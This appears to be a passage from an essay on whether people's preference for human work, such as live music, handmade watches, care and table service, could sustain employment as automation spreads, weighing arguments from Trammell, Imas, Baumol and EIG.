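where K is the quantity of machine-made goods, L is the quantity of human work and N stands for how good and varied the machine-made goods are. Human work is limited by the number of people, so let L stay at 1. If N is fixed, people soon have nearly all the machine-made goods they could want, and extra ones become almost worthless to them. If N grows as fast as K, they never reach that point. Assuming that prices reflect what one more unit is worth to buyers, the formula gives very different results in the two cases.

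| Quantity of machine-made goods, K | Share of spending on human work if N stays at 1 | Share if N grows with K |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 9% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 1% |

Trammell thinks history looks more like the right-hand column. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people invented cars and smartphones, and the share spent on singers is still close to zero. He also cites Joachim Hubmer, who found that richer American households spend a larger share of their money on labour-intensive goods, yet labour's share of the country's income has fallen as companies found new uses for machines. Imas told Patel that changes in accounting may explain much of that fall.

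Imas replies that machine-made goods displaced craftsmen when most households were too poor to ignore the savings, and that people will return to human work once ordinary goods are cheap enough. The rich already buy handmade clothes and art. In a comment below the essay, Trammell objects that the rich have spent more than the poor on such things since the Dark Ages, and that the rest of us have not followed them despite now being hundreds of times richer than people were then. I find Trammell's the stronger argument about labour's share of income, and Imas concedes that the share may fall.

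But pay could rise even if labour's share of the economy shrank. If the economy grew twentyfold while labour's share fell from 60 per cent to 6, total wages would still double. People could live well on their wages while owning very little of the economy. Trammell thinks wages may well rise, though he doesn't rule out a fall to nothing.

Competition for people's time is one thing that could reduce employment in human-made goods. A concert takes an evening, whatever the ticket costs. If machines offer a much more enjoyable way to spend that evening, people may not go to the concert even if it is free.

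### Who could pay

The workers in Baumol's model can afford lessons because automation raises their wages. If automation takes their wages away instead, the people who want human work may not have the money to pay for it. Human workers also spend part of their earnings on machine-made goods, as Patel points out, and that money leaves the human economy because machines don't buy anything from people for its human touch.

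Suppose human workers spend 60 per cent of their pay on one another's work and the rest on machine-made goods. If the owners of the machines spend $100 on human work, the people they pay will spend $60 of it on other people's work, those people will spend $36, and so on, for a total of $250 spent on human work. If workers spend only 10 per cent of their pay on one another's work, the total is about $111. Either way, most workers depend on how much human work the owners choose to buy.

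If the richest 1 per cent of American households owned everything, each would have to pay for the work of nearly 50 people to employ today's workforce, even with the more generous figure. That seems far more staff than most rich families would want. The same spending would be ordinary if it were spread over all households, so the number of jobs depends heavily on how widely people share the gains from automation.

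In *AI and the Economics of the Human Touch*, an essay from the American think tank EIG, the economist Adam Ozimek makes redistribution part of his hopeful case. He also proposes a wage subsidy, in which the government tops up pay to attract more workers and employers to jobs with some demand. He calls sharing the income a political problem rather than an economic one. That is fair, but his forecast then depends on governments doing something American voters have often resisted.

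Imas thinks the rich will keep spending on human work because nobody has enough status. But the rich could also compete for status in ways that employ few people. Forethought's essay mentions sports teams and space companies, and notes that some people compete simply to be the richest. If the companies they own run on machines, most of their money will not go to workers.

### Status and famous makers

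Status is relative, so people can't all gain it by spending more. This doesn't necessarily limit employment, because those who fall behind may spend more to catch up. But if tens of millions of people worked at making goods by hand, handmade goods would be too common to set their owners apart the way a Nautilus does now. Buyers who wanted to stand out would have to look for particular makers, and a few famous makers would get much of the money.

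Trammell allows that labour's share of income could stay high because of a handful of top entertainers while everyone else's wages shrank in comparison. How concentrated earnings become in a particular trade depends on how many customers one person can serve. Millions of people can read the same novelist, but Philippe Dufour could make at most about twenty Simplicity watches a year, so the collectors he turned away had to wait or buy from someone else. Handwork spreads demand among makers because each has so few hours to sell. Famous companies can get around this limit by using machines, as Rolex does, if their customers accept it.

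### Whether the taste will last

People who grow up with AI may not share their parents' preference for human work. There seems to be no good evidence on this yet, since the first children to grow up with chatbots are still young. Korinek and Juelfs give one reason to expect the preference to weaken, at least in serious matters. If artificial judges are fairer and self-driving cars kill fewer people, insisting on a human judge or driver will seem cruel.

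Music is the best precedent for how demand for human work holds up among people who grew up with the machine-made version. Edison's phonograph dates from 1877 and the player piano from 1895, so nearly everyone alive grew up with recorded music. People still pay to hear mediocre bands in bars when they could listen to the greatest performances ever recorded almost for free. EIG counts more than 200,000 working musicians and composers in the United States, more than at any time since 1850.

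But a reader of the essay pointed out that the American population has grown over four and a half times since 1900, while the number of musicians has grown only two and a half times. There are now about half as many musicians per person as there were then. The taste for live music has lasted, but it supports a smaller share of workers than it did when almost all music was live.

### Human-made goods and human presence

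The buyer of a handmade watch pays for work that is already finished, while a concertgoer pays to have the musicians there. Baumol made a similar distinction between work that is only a means of producing something and work that is itself the product. A half-hour quintet takes two and a half hours of labour, and audiences would not want the five players to finish it in half the time. The same is often true of teaching and care, because students and patients want somebody's attention.

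Work that requires a person's presence can employ many more people than making durable goods. A good watch can last for generations, so new watches compete with old ones, just as new novels compete with every novel still in print. Nursing can't be resold, and even the most famous nurse can look after only a few patients at once. It is also easier to verify that a person is present than that a person made something, at least until robots can pass for people. The main weakness of this kind of work is that it takes up the customer's time, whereas people can wear a handmade watch while doing anything else.

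Most of the jobs in the hopeful forecasts depend on a person being present. Imas estimates that the sectors he has in mind, including education, care and hospitality, employ nearly 50 million people in the United States, or roughly three in ten workers. But most of those people have their jobs because no machine can yet do the work. The figure suggests how many jobs a preference for humans might protect, but it isn't evidence that the preference is strong enough to protect them.

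Better evidence comes from jobs that companies have already tried to automate. The restaurant chain Chili's put ordering tablets in 125 restaurants in 2013, and many others have since done the same, yet the United States still has 1.9 million waiters. EIG treats this as proof that diners want to be served by a person. That is partly right, since expensive restaurants use more staff and fewer tablets, but restaurants also need waiters to carry plates, which a tablet can't do. Starbucks is a stronger case, because it already had machines to make the coffee. According to Imas, it cut staff and automated more of the work, decided this had been a mistake, and is now hiring more baristas for each shop.

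Even a strong preference for human work may protect only part of a job. Imas told Patel that a doctor is a better example than a ballerina, since patients might let AI do everything except deliver the diagnosis and offer support. If those two tasks take a tenth of a doctor's day, the same number of patients will need only a tenth as many doctors, unless each patient gets much more of the doctor's time, which richer patients might well want. The job would also call for different skills, and some excellent diagnosticians would be bad at it. In *After Work, We'll Have Each Other*, Collier describes an "emerging consensus" that relationships are what will be left for people, and asks how anyone would get these jobs.

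The watch trade suggests that human-made goods can earn a great deal of money while employing few people. The Swiss industry sells worldwide with about 65,000 workers, many of whom do no handwork. A hundred luxury trades of that size would employ 6.5 million people, or about 0.2 per cent of the world's workers. Crafts that sell cheaper things to local customers could employ more, but they couldn't charge Swiss prices. The watch trade is much weaker evidence about teachers and nurses, because most buyers never meet the people who made their watch, and because nobody has yet offered schools or hospitals a cheap machine that does the whole job.
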